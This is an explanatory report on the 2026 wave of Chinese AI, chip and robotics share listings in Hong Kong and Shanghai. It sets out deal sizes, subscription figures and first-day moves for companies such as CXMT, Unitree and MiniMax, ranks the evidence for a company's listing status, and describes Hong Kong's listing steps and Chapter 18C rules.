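# Chinese AI stock market listings after July 2026: who had listed, who had filed and who was expected

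## What counts as listed, filed or expected

In July and August 2026 a series of Chinese companies in artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips and robotics sold shares to the public in Hong Kong and Shanghai. New and secondary listings on the two exchanges raised more than $54 billion between January and the end of August, against about $46 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the data firm LSEG in *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026). Many more companies had applied to list or were preparing to. The press wrote about all these companies in similar language, so it is often hard to tell from a news story whether a company has listed, has filed or is only expected to list.

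### What a share offering does

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company usually issues new shares and keeps the money, which it does not have to repay. This is especially important for AI firms because many still run at a loss and want capital for growth, as CNA's *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026) noted. Founders, employees with shares and funds that invested early get a market price for their holdings and can eventually sell them.

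A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots in Hangzhou, offered about 40.45 million shares at 150.8 yuan each, or 10% of the company after the sale, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree to debut on Shanghai market Wednesday* (2026). The sale raised about 6.1 billion yuan and valued the whole company at about 61 billion. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. The pre-money valuation, which excludes that cash, was about 54.9 billion. After the sale, the valuation can change quickly with the share price, but this doesn't change the amount the company raised. Unitree's offer price was already 219 times its earnings per share. The shares then rose 460% on their first day, which valued the company at roughly 340 billion yuan, and by 28 August they had fallen more than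 40% from their first-day peak, as Chan reported.

A lock-up is a period in which an investor may not sell. It stops early holders from selling their shares as soon as trading opens, so the first prices come from trading in the small part of the company that is not locked up. Some lock-ups begin well before an IPO. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) cites a report in The Information that commercial investors in the model developer DeepSeek accepted a five-year lock-up.

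"Times subscribed" means the number of shares applied for divided by the number on offer. The figure in a headline usually covers only the portion for individual (retail) investors, and it varies enormously. Unitree's was more than 8,000, according to Cheng (2026), in *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut*. DealStreetAsia's *CXMT'S $8.6b Shanghai IPO reflects investor caution amid tech selloff* treated the memory chip maker's figure of about 244 as a sign of caution because most recent Chinese IPOs had drawn far more. Applicants who expect to receive a small fraction of the shares they request have a reason to request more, and some borrow to do so. Individual investors in Zhongji Innolight, a supplier of data centre parts, took out HK$55.99 billion in margin loans for a retail portion that was 9.17 times oversubscribed, according to TechNode (2026).

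High demand for an IPO is a poor guide to how the shares will perform afterwards. ET Net's *Listed IPO Information* (2026), a table of recent Hong Kong listings, shows similar subscription rates for Robotechnik (8.65 times) and Xinde Semi (9.84 times). On 24 November, Robotechnik's shares were 64% below their offer price, while Xinde Semi's were 44% above. Shares in a drug company fell 23% on their first day, although the offering had been subscribed more than 5,200 times.

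The two main kinds of share are A shares, which trade in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing, and H shares, which are shares of a mainland-incorporated company that trade in Hong Kong. China limits foreign purchases on its mainland exchanges, so, as Chan explained, many companies add a Hong Kong listing to reach international investors. The two kinds have separate prices. When Zhongji Innolight, which already traded in Shenzhen, opened in Hong Kong on 30 July, its H shares closed down 2.04% and its A shares closed down 9.15%, according to Caixin's *Zhongji Innolight Slides in Hong Kong Debut Following $7 Billion IPO* (2026). Chinese companies whose parent is incorporated outside the mainland, such as the Cayman Islands-incorporated search company Baidu, also trade in Hong Kong, but their shares are not H shares.

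### The kinds of company behind "AI listings"

Five kinds of business are labelled AI companies. Model developers, such as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), build the large language models behind chatbots. AI chip designers develop the processors that train and run these models; Shanghai Biren, for example, develops graphics processing units (Fortune, 2026). Memory makers produce the chips that hold data while a processor works on it. Robot makers build machines that China presents as what The Star's *Firms line up IPOs to pitch for next phase of AI* (2026) calls the "next phase" of AI. The article counted at least 46 robotics-related companies in Hong Kong's listing queue. Suppliers of data centre parts include Zhongji Innolight, whose optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers can exchange data over fibre.

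These businesses depend on AI to very different degrees. A model developer sells nothing else, while a memory maker's chips also go into phones and personal computers. The "AI" label can hide this difference. For example, The Express Tribune's *China AI firms eye Hong Kong listings* (2026), a Reuters story, has a second headline that refers to hardware companies. The category also has no obvious boundary. The larger Hong Kong listings in the week to 10 July included a developer of self-driving software, a producer of semiconductor wafers and a maker of drill bits (Bochanis and Kennedy, *International IPO Weekly Winners & Losers*, 2026).

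The broadest count of July 2026 listings includes companies in every industry. Mainland exchanges gained 14 listings that month, which raised 97.61 billion yuan, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Shanghai Association* (2026). For Hong Kong, BusinessToday's *Hong Kong IPO Fundraising Soars 154% In First 7 Months* (2026) put IPO fundraising at HK$328.2 billion for January to July, and The Standard's *Hong Kong records 87 new listings in 1H 2026* (2026) put it at HK$210.2 billion for January to June, which leaves HK$118 billion for July. The mainland and Hong Kong totals for July add up to roughly $29 billion.

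July's large deals in memory and data centre parts total about $15 billion, made up of CXMT's $8.6 billion and Zhongji Innolight's $6.8 billion. Including Luxshare, an Apple supplier that Chan also linked to demand for advanced technology, would add $3.1 billion. None of the large July deals involved a developer of AI models, because MiniMax and Zhipu had listed in January. None involved a robot maker either, as Unitree started trading on 19 August.

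Shanghai's July IPO total is especially easy to misread because nearly all of the money must have gone to CXMT. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) recorded two IPOs that month, CXMT and a drug maker, which together raised 67.61 billion yuan. The drug maker's entire market value was only 11.48 billion yuan at the end of the month, even after its shares had more than tripled on their first day. In Hong Kong, about two thirds of the month's total went to two companies that already traded in Shenzhen. Luxshare raised HK$24.3 billion, according to DLA Piper (2026), the law firm that advised it, and Zhongji Innolight raised HK$53.41 billion. Hong Kong counts such offerings as IPOs, but a count of companies new to the stock market would exclude both.

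### A ladder of evidence

A claim that a company is listing can rest on anything from a live share price to a guess, so the table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) registers mainland IPOs and must clear Chinese companies' listings abroad, including those in Hong Kong. Tutoring is the supervised preparation a company completes before applying for a mainland IPO.

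| Evidence | Who can verify it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Shares trading | Anyone | The exchange's price page, under the company's stock code |
| Regulator's approval | Anyone, after publication | CSRC notices; the exchange's review results; the company's listing documents |
| Published application | Anyone | The disclosure site of the Hong Kong or mainland exchange |
| Confidential filing that the company has announced | The company and the exchange; outsiders can check only the announcement | The exchange's news site, if the company or its parent already trades |
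| Tutoring record | Anyone | Disclosures by the CSRC and its local offices |
| Bank hired, or shareholders asked to approve | The company, the bank and the shareholders | Notices of shareholder meetings, if the company already trades; otherwise no public record |
| Report from unnamed sources | The reporter and the sources | The original article, and later events |
| Speculation | Nobody | Nowhere |

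It is easy to check whether a company's shares are trading, and worth doing even when the company has set a listing date. ET Net lists three companies with listing dates between September and November 2026 but no offer price, and shows "Suspended" where the price should be.

A company needs two approvals to list in Shanghai, first from the exchange, which carries out its own review, and then from the CSRC, which registers the listing. The Star reported at the start of June that Unitree had received approval for a Shanghai listing, while an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, dated its regulatory approval to July. Both can be right, and the June approval was presumably the exchange's. Caixin's *The Week Ahead (Aug. 10-16)* (2026) reported that Unitree had cleared both steps before it opened subscriptions on 10 August.

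A published application shows that a company wants to list and has made its accounts public, but it doesn't guarantee a listing. The *Report on Initial Public Offering Applications, Delisting and Suspensions* (2026) from HKEX, which operates the Hong Kong exchange, covers 816 applications to the exchange's Main Board in the year to 31 August. Of these, 104 had ended in a listing, 20 had approval and were waiting to list, 501 were still under review, and 191 had lapsed, been withdrawn or otherwise failed. HKEX rejected no applications in that period and returned one. A company can renew a lapsed application within three months, and HKEX treats the renewal as the same application. Lapses should also become rarer, because under a waiver that HKEX (2026) announced on 21 August, eligible applications stay valid for twelve months instead of six.

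The Shanghai exchange itself discloses when it has accepted an application. It did so for XPHOR, a silicon photonics company, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). CCPIT later reported that the filing had moved to the inquiry phase, in which the exchange questions the applicant.

A company with no public application may still have filed in Hong Kong, which lets specialist technology and biotechnology companies apply confidentially, according to The Standard's *HKEX sees half new IPO applications from tech firms*. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets 2026 Mid-Year Review* (2026) put the number of active applicants at over 500, of which 443 were public on 26 June, so at least several dozen had applied confidentially.

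A listed parent company sometimes discloses a subsidiary's confidential filing. On 7 December 2025 Baidu (2025) told investors that it was assessing a separate listing for Kunlunxin, its AI chip business, and gave "no assurance" that the listing would go ahead. Less than four weeks later, Baidu's *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board* (2026) disclosed that Kunlunxin had filed confidentially on 1 January. It also said the exchange had confirmed that Baidu could proceed with the spin-off, which is permission to separate the business, not approval of the listing. A private company with no listed parent usually has no reason to publish such a notice. If its confidential filing is known only from a newspaper's unnamed sources, the claim belongs with the other reports from unnamed sources.

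A tutoring record is official and public, but it ranks lower because the company has not yet applied for anything. MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement at the end of May 2026, and the CSRC disclosed this the next day, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). By then its shares had traded in Hong Kong for months, so MiniMax was both "listed" and "preparing to list". Either description is misleading without the name of the exchange.

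Hiring a bank costs a company little and doesn't commit it to listing. A shareholder vote is somewhat better evidence that a company will list, because the company has to put a proposal in writing, but an approved listing may still never take place.

Reports from unnamed sources can be very accurate. On 16 June, Reuters' *AI Optical Parts Maker Zhongji Innolight Eyes $7 Billion Hong Kong Listing* (2026) cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan, who expected the listing to launch as early as mid-July and raise up to $7 billion. The company sold $6.81 billion of shares, which began trading on 30 July. But when Reuters published the report, Zhongji Innolight was already meeting investors and had a definite plan for sources to describe. A report about a listing a year away is based on much less, even if the source is well placed.

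### Placing a sentence from *Fortune*

On 23 July 2026, Gordon wrote in *Fortune* that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were headed for an IPO, "according to media reports, at least". Gordon cited no exchange or CSRC record and no statement from either company, and mentioned no bank, so the claim belongs with reports from unnamed sources. For Moonshot, the article links to a Bloomberg story from two days earlier, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. It names no outlet for DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai.

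Gordon's article used the same verb, "pursuing", for DeepSeek and Unitree, so its wording could not show how far along either company was. Unitree already had regulatory approval and was less than three weeks from taking orders for its shares. Vague wording can also make a company seem less far along than it is. At the end of August, Chan described the robot maker Deep Robotics as one of several companies "looking to" hold an IPO, although The Star had named it in June among those that had already filed.

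### Why 31 August 2026

Companies can move from expected to filed to listed, or drop out, so a statement about a company's status needs a date. This report uses 31 August 2026 and notes later changes up to 6 December 2026. The August date takes in all of July and August, and it matches an official count, since HKEX's *Progress Report for New Listing Applications* (2026) is updated on the last trading day of each month. Recent accounts are also available. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *New Growth Drivers, Optimized Structure and Stronger Performance* (2026) confirmed in early September that every company on the exchange had published its half-year report.

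A fixed reference date also settles close cases. Shein, a fashion retailer rather than an AI company, was due to start trading in Hong Kong on 1 September. On the reference date it had approval and had set its terms but was not yet listed.

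## Companies already trading by the end of August 2026

Ten companies that the press covered as part of China's AI listing boom were trading on 31 August 2026. Two chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed in Shanghai in December 2025. Four more followed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the last four listed in July and August. In the table, the first-day change is measured from the offer price to the closing price, and a dash marks an unconfirmed figure. "Second listing" means that the company's shares already traded on another exchange.

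| Company | Kind | Exchange | First trading day | Money raised | Offer price | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI chip designer | Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | 8 billion yuan | 114.28 yuan | +425% |
| MetaX | AI chip designer | Shanghai | 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | 104.66 yuan | +693% |
| Biren | AI chip designer | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | HK$5.58 billion | HK$19.60 | +76% |
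| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Model developer | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | HK$4.35 billion | — | — |
| MiniMax | Model developer | Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 | HK$4.8 billion | HK$165 | +109% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI chip designer | Hong Kong | January 2026 | — | — | — |
| Luxshare | Electronics manufacturer | Hong Kong (second listing) | 9 July 2026 | HK$24.3 billion | — | down more than 9% |
| CXMT | Memory maker | Shanghai | 27 July 2026 | 57.9 billion yuan, or 66.6 billion with the over-allotment | 8.66 yuan | +466% |
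| Zhongji Innolight | Data centre parts | Hong Kong (second listing) | 30 July 2026 | HK$53.41 billion | — | −2% |
| Unitree | Robot maker | Shanghai | 19 August 2026 | 6.1 billion yuan | 150.80 yuan | +460% |

The first-day changes for Moore Threads, MetaX and CXMT are official figures from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Unitree's comes from Liu and Zhang (2026), *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* confirm Zhipu's listing date in Hong Kong, but they use its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and the stock code 2513, so a search for "Zhipu" or "Z.ai" may miss it.

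Headlines often use a first-day gain measured before the close. CXMT's shares opened 471.6% above the offer price, according to Caixin's *CXMT Tops 4.1 Trillion Yuan as AI, Memory Bets Drive Post-IPO Rally* (2026). They were up 531% at midday, according to China Daily's *CXMT debuts as most valuable A-share stock, surpassing Intel in market value* (2026), and closed up 466%. The gap between open and close was larger for Unitree, which opened up 629% at 1,100 yuan and closed about 23% below that price. DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?* (2026) gave only the opening figure.

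### The December and January listings

Moore Threads, often called "China's Nvidia", designs graphics processing units. Its shares closed their first day of trading at 600.50 yuan, which valued the company at about 282 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *Moore Threads Soars Over Fivefold as ‘China’s Nvidia’ Makes Shanghai Trading Debut*. MetaX, which makes similar chips, listed twelve days later. Its shares rose as much as 755% that morning and closed 693% higher, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut*.

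Large first-day gains are normal in Shanghai. All eight companies that listed there in December 2025, including a pharmaceutical company, gained at least 146% on their first day, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange figures. The median gain was about 239%. A share price that doubles or triples on a Shanghai debut is therefore no sign of special interest in AI. However, Moore Threads and MetaX had the two largest gains of the eight.

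The four January companies all listed in Hong Kong under Chapter 18C of the listing rules, which admits specialist technology companies, including some with no profit. *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026) described Zhipu and MiniMax as the world's first listed large language model companies.

Biren sold 284.8 million shares at the top of its price range. Institutions ordered nearly 26 times the shares on offer to them and retail investors about 2,348 times, according to The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). An investor who applied for one lot, the minimum application, had a 5% chance of getting it. According to ET Net, an investor had to apply for 250 lots to be certain of receiving one.

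MiniMax's offering notice, *Global Offering*, set a maximum price of HK$165 for about 25.4 million shares, which would have raised HK$4.19 billion. The company priced its shares at that maximum and raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a summary by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the company. The notice included an option to enlarge the offering, which would explain the extra 15%. The shares closed at HK$345 on the first day, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026).

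Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion in its IPO, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026). Its largest share sale came six months later. On 8 July it set terms to sell 19.78 million new H shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each, for about HK$31.4 billion before costs, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026). This was more than seven times what the IPO raised. Zhipu had been trading in Hong Kong since January, so the July sale was not a new listing.

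### CXMT's offering

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, a type of memory chip. It started in the eastern city of Hefei in 2016. By 2025 it shipped roughly 8% of the world's DRAM, compared with 36% for Samsung, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *A Chinese chip maker’s shares surged 466% in their first day* (Chan, 2026).

CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). It raised almost twice as much, 57.9 billion yuan, by selling 6.688 billion shares, 10% of the company, at 8.66 yuan each. That price valued the whole company at about 579 billion yuan.

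Reports put the proceeds at between $8 billion and $8.6 billion, with the differences due to rounding and exchange rates. Gordon used $8 billion, and China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) gave $8.1 billion for the same 57.9 billion yuan. At the exchange rate most outlets used in July, the figure is about $8.6 billion.

The offering also had an over-allotment option that could increase it by 15%, to 7.691 billion shares and 66.6 billion yuan, according to Deloitte (2026), whose China firm worked on the listing. Under such an option, the banks running the sale sell extra shares at the offer price. If the market price then falls below the offer price, the banks can buy back the extra shares in the market, which supports the price. If the market price stays above the offer price, the company issues the extra shares and keeps the money.

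The Shanghai Stock Exchange appears to have counted the larger amount for CXMT, 66.6 billion yuan, in its July total of 67.61 billion. That leaves about 1 billion for the drug maker that listed in the same month. The smaller amount, 57.9 billion, would leave almost 10 billion, which is far too much for a company of its size.

Either amount is a record for the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, noted that CXMT's offering had overtaken that of the chip manufacturer SMIC. At the end of August, Fortune (2026) still ranked CXMT's offering second, the position it would have held if it had raised its original target of 29.5 billion yuan. For comparison, all the technology companies that listed on the mainland between January and 18 June 2026 raised a total of $3.1 billion, according to LSEG data in AsiaOne.

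CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July, the date Reuters had reported from unnamed sources in the mid-July story that DealStreetAsia carried. They closed that day at 49 yuan, which valued the company at about 3.28 trillion yuan and made it the most valuable company on any mainland exchange, ahead of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Chan noted that CXMT was still worth less than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, the three largest DRAM makers.

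CXMT received none of this increase. The shares it had sold for 57.9 billion yuan were worth about 328 billion at the close, a paper gain of roughly 270 billion for the buyers. Earlier investors gained more. The Hefei government, the largest shareholder group, had an estimated paper profit of 1.16 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026).

CXMT's shares continued to rise. The Shanghai Stock Exchange put the company's market value at 3.61 trillion yuan at the end of July, and Caixin reported that it exceeded 4.1 trillion on 17 August, when the shares reached a record high. This was about 25% above the first-day close.

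### Why CXMT's demand looked weak

The retail portion of CXMT's offering was 243.93 times subscribed. Investors applied for nearly 817 billion shares, and about 3.35 billion were initially available. This demand triggered a clawback, which moved about 502 million shares from institutions to retail investors. The transfer increased the retail portion to 3.85 billion shares and reduced the subscription rate to 212 times. Liu (2026), in *Chinese memory giant CXMT oversubscribed 212 times in mega Shanghai IPO*, applied the figure of 212 to the shares initially available, but it fits only the enlarged portion.

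A rate of 212 times means that 0.47% of applications succeeded. According to DealStreetAsia, this was the highest success rate in the STAR Market's history, up from a previous record of roughly 0.3%. The rate had been about 0.033% for MetaX, according to Jiemian News' *China's MetaX debuts as homegrown GPU makers rush to market*, and was 0.018% for Unitree a month later. An application for CXMT shares was therefore about 14 times as likely to succeed as one for MetaX shares.

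Reuters attributed the difference to investor caution. Technology shares were falling, and the STAR 50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, had lost nearly 20% since 1 July. Investors also feared that very large IPOs would draw money away from other shares. The official Shanghai Securities Journal tried to reassure them with an article saying there was "no need to worry too much about CXMT's IPO".

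CXMT's offering was far larger than other companies', which explains at least part of the difference. Its retail portion alone was worth 33.3 billion yuan, more than five times Unitree's entire IPO. Investors could not apply for five times as much, because their number of lottery entries depends on the value of the Shanghai-listed shares they already own. A falling market lowers that value, so applications can fall even when investors are as keen as before.

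The number of applicants also suggests high interest. More than 9.4 million accounts applied for CXMT shares, and about 9.8 million applied for Unitree's, even though Unitree's subscription rate was many times higher. Liu reported that 285 institutional investors and their funds made valid bids for nearly 463 times the CXMT shares initially set aside for them. The bidders included 153 funds run by High-Flyer, the hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

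Investors may still have been more cautious than in a rising market. But the low subscription rate is weak evidence of this, because an offering this large would probably have had a low rate in any market.

### How individual investors behaved in July

On 30 July CNA described a "retail frenzy" over AI listings, with investors anticipating more of them. This came two weeks after the reports of caution, and in a month when the STAR 50 fell 25.9%. Demand for new shares in Shanghai can stay high in a falling market because applicants pay nothing in advance, and pay the offer price only if they are allotted shares. Since new shares usually rise sharply on their first day, applying for almost every IPO makes sense even for someone who is pessimistic about the market or has no view about the company.

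*CXMT's mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder's fund* (Liu, 2026) reports two applicants' reasons for seeking shares. Luo Yi, a 60-year-old investor from Sichuan, applied for 86,000 shares although she knew little about the chip industry. Her account manager had told her that, because the sale was so large, she might have a better chance of an allotment than in most IPOs. Kevin Chen, who works for a state-owned company in Shanghai, said that winning an allotment in a mainland IPO usually "means making money".

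Luo's account manager was right about her chances. Each lottery entry was for 500 shares, which cost 4,330 yuan, so an application for 86,000 shares gave her 172 entries. Each entry had a 0.47% chance of winning, so she had a roughly 55% chance of winning at least once. Her application was also close to the average size. There were about 7.7 million winning entries for 9.4 million accounts, or about 0.8 per account, and her 172 entries would also win about 0.8 times on average. "212 times subscribed" therefore doesn't mean that only one applicant in 212 received shares.

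A winning entry for CXMT showed a profit of about 20,000 yuan at the first-day close, which was small by the standards of 2026. One for Unitree showed a profit of about 347,000 yuan. The Business Times' *‘Big fat tickets’* (2026) reported that an unusually large number of listings that year had earned investors more than 100,000 yuan from a single winning allotment, and its headline compared such a win to six months' pay.

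Many individuals also applied in Hong Kong, where MiniMax and Biren each attracted more than 400,000 retail investors in January (Caixin, 2026). In July, however, the frenzy was mainly in Shanghai. Zhongji Innolight's retail portion in Hong Kong was only 9.17 times subscribed, possibly because its smallest lot was the most expensive in Hong Kong IPO history, which may have excluded small investors (Zoe SL Chan, 2026, *Zhongji sets highest subscription threshold in Hong Kong IPO history*).

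Some investors blamed CXMT's IPO for the fall in other technology shares. On 20 July, successful subscribers had to pay 33.3 billion yuan for their CXMT shares, and investors withdrew a net 23 billion yuan or more from technology hardware shares, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 21)* (2026). The main indexes fell again on 27 July, when CXMT began trading and drew money from the rest of the market.

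The IPO can explain only part of the fall. The STAR 50 had already lost nearly 20% before any retail investor paid for CXMT shares, although some people may have sold in anticipation. AI shares were also falling worldwide. In the last days of July, Micron's shares lost more than 10% in a day and South Korea's main index closed 40% below its record, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). The article also cited a report that Chinese state-owned entities had bought $9 billion of shares to support the market.

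### Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight

The two large Hong Kong offerings in July were second listings. Luxshare began trading on 9 July after raising about $3.1 billion, the city's largest offering of 2026 at that point. Zoe SL Chan (2026) reported in *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI* that Luxshare's shares fell more than 9% that day.

Zhongji Innolight took the record three weeks later with $6.8 billion, less than the $8 billion that Gordon had said it planned a week before. It began trading on the day a fall in AI hardware shares cut the combined value of Innolight and two other Chinese AI suppliers by more than $50 billion. Its H shares were down 5% at one point, according to ChinaTechNews, and closed down about 2%.

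These results are not comparable with CXMT's 466% rise in the same week. When a company's shares already trade in Shenzhen, their price is public, and its new Hong Kong shares are unlikely to trade at several times that price. A company listing for the first time has no market price to guide it, so its offer price can turn out to be far too low. A small first-day fall in a second listing mostly reflects that day's market.

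About half of the roughly $19 billion that the four July and August offerings raised, not counting CXMT's over-allotment, went to Luxshare and Innolight.

The press sometimes calls such an offering a "secondary listing", as Gordon did for Luxshare. In Hong Kong's rules, the term covers only companies that another exchange mainly regulates. Baidu has a secondary listing in Hong Kong, which it plans to convert to a primary one.

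### Other listings in the same period

The table omits some Chinese technology listings. Several smaller chip companies listed in Shanghai in December 2025, including Maxone Semiconductor and Xiamen Ux IC, whose shares rose 166% and 347% on their first day, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. SJ Semiconductor and Semight Instruments had also listed on the mainland by late June 2026. By then, SJ Semiconductor's shares had risen more than eightfold from the offer price and Semight's nearly 28-fold, according to AsiaOne.

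Ng counted six Chapter 18C listings in Hong Kong in the first three months of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025. Aaj English TV reported that OmniVision and GigaDevice, two chip companies already trading in Shanghai, were taking orders around the start of the year for Hong Kong offerings of about $600 million each.

Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip designer backed by Tencent, was not yet trading on 31 August 2026 because it was still taking online orders for its IPO in September. Investors ordered 6,109 times the shares available in the online portion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame's IPO draws 6,109 times online demand* (2026).

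## How a company lists in Hong Kong

A Chinese company needs clearance in both Hong Kong and Beijing before it can list in Hong Kong. The city's exchange reviews the application alongside the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, and the CSRC in Beijing must separately clear the listing. The table gives the steps in order, though steps 3 and 4 overlap because the company files with the CSRC soon after it applies to the exchange.

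| Step | What outsiders can see | Does it commonly stall? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the company that will list | Usually nothing | Yes, if an offshore structure has to go |
| 2. Appoint sponsor banks | Usually nothing | No |
| 3. Apply to the exchange | A draft prospectus, if the company publishes it | Yes, over regulators' questions |
| 4. Clear the CSRC | A notice on the CSRC's website | Yes, over ownership and structure |
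| 5. Pass the exchange's hearing | A near-final prospectus, some days later | Rarely |
| 6. Market and price the shares | The prospectus and usually a price range | Sometimes, in a weak market |
| 7. Allot the shares | The final price and the level of demand | Rarely |
| 8. Start trading | A live share price | Rarely |

### Choosing the company that lists

A mainland company can sell its shares in Hong Kong as H shares, as Zhipu did. In a red-chip structure, a holding company outside the mainland, often in the Cayman Islands, owns or controls the Chinese business and sells its own shares instead. Many start-ups set up such a holding company early because foreign funds find it easier to buy and sell its shares.

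Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, including internet services and telecoms. In those industries, the holding company often controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares, an arrangement known as a variable interest entity (VIE). Shareholders' claim on the business then depends on those contracts. MiniMax listed through a Cayman company with a VIE, according to Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026).

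### Sponsors and the application

A sponsor is a bank that investigates the company, helps write the prospectus and answers to the regulators for the quality of the work. The company must appoint one at least two months before it applies. On 30 January 2026 the SFC ordered sponsors to review their procedures because of "serious deficiencies" in new listing documents, and HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) cites this warning.

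The application includes a draft prospectus, which the exchange calls an Application Proof. If the draft is not substantially complete, the exchange returns the application and the company must wait eight weeks before it can reapply. Since July 2026 the exchange has published its reasons for returning an application and named the law firms, accountants and other advisers who worked on it. Previously the sponsor was the only adviser it named. About a quarter of respondents to HKEX's consultation opposed naming the others, and some argued that a law firm could suffer for mistakes it had no part in.

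Applications are very rarely returned, and most of the delay comes later, when the exchange and the SFC send questions and the company revises its draft. An application that runs out of time during this stage lapses. A lapse can mean that the company gave up, or that its answers or CSRC clearance took too long.

### Who may file confidentially

Before May 2025 the exchange accepted confidential applications only from certain companies already listed elsewhere, or by special permission. In May 2025 it opened the option to biotechnology and specialist technology companies. On 24 July 2026 it extended the option to every new applicant, with immediate effect, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). HKEX now calls this "non-public filing" and expects it to become standard practice.

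A company that files this way does not have to publish anything until after its hearing. It then releases a near-final prospectus, called the Post Hearing Information Pack, and on the same day names the banks coordinating the sale. The pack must appear before the banks start taking orders from institutions or give them a draft prospectus, whichever comes first. A company can also choose to publish its latest draft earlier, for example to speak to more investors. HKEX requires such a draft to carry a warning that its publication does not indicate how far the review has progressed.

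Since the July change, an empty search on the exchange's website no longer suggests that a company hasn't applied, whatever its industry. A listed parent's silence is also weaker evidence than before that its subsidiary hasn't applied. When Baidu disclosed Kunlunxin's confidential filing in January 2026, the rules required the parent to announce it at the time of filing. A parent can now generally wait until the subsidiary's post-hearing pack appears, unless the filing is inside information or news of it leaks.

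In July, the exchange gave up its power to make applicants publish their drafts if their applications became public knowledge. A newspaper report of a confidential filing may therefore stay unconfirmed for months even if it is correct.

In the consultation, 12% of respondents opposed confidential filing for all applicants. Some argued that early publication gives analysts time to examine a company and pushes it to submit a better first draft. HKEX answered that the post-hearing pack is more reliable than a first draft, and it declined to set a minimum period between the pack and the share offer. MiniMax's pack, for example, appeared ten days before the offer opened and sixteen days before applications closed, with Christmas and New Year in between.

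### The Chapter 18C tests

Chapter 18C covers five groups of industries, including next-generation information technology (such as AI) and advanced hardware (such as chips and robots). A company outside these industries can still apply if it persuades HKEX that it has the same attributes, but it must first ask HKEX for confidential guidance.

The rules distinguish between a Commercial Company, which had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year, and a Pre-Commercial Company, which had less and faces stricter tests.

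| Test | Commercial Company | Pre-Commercial Company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, latest audited year | At least HK$250 million | Below HK$250 million |
| Market value at listing, until 31 August 2027 | At least HK$4 billion | At least HK$8 billion |
| Research spending, as a share of operating costs | At least 15% | At least 30%, or 50% if revenue is below HK$150 million |
| Combined stake of experienced investors at listing | 10% to 20% | 15% to 25% |
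| Cash available | No special test | 125% of the next twelve months' costs |

Many guides still give the older minimum market values of HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion, which appear in MinterEllison's *The Hong Kong Stock Exchange welcomes Specialist Technology Companies* (2023). The SFC and the exchange lowered these minimums for three years from 1 September 2024. The exchange had first proposed even higher minimums of HK$8 billion and HK$15 billion (HKEX, 2023), so the minimum for a company with little revenue is now about half of the original proposal.

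A company must meet the research test in at least two of its last three financial years, and over the three years combined. In another late concession, the exchange added the 30% band for companies close to the revenue threshold, according to Charltons' *New HKEX Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies Launches 31 March 2023* (2023).

The investor test makes up for the lack of a profit record by requiring that professional investors, whom the exchange calls "sophisticated independent investors", have already invested in the company. According to PwC's *HKEx New Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies* (2023), between two and five of them must have invested at least twelve months before the application. A start-up that takes its first outside money late may therefore have to wait a year before it can apply. Together, the two to five early investors must hold at least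 10% of the company or have put in HK$1.5 billion. The combined stake in the table also counts later investors, and the required percentage falls as the company's market value rises.

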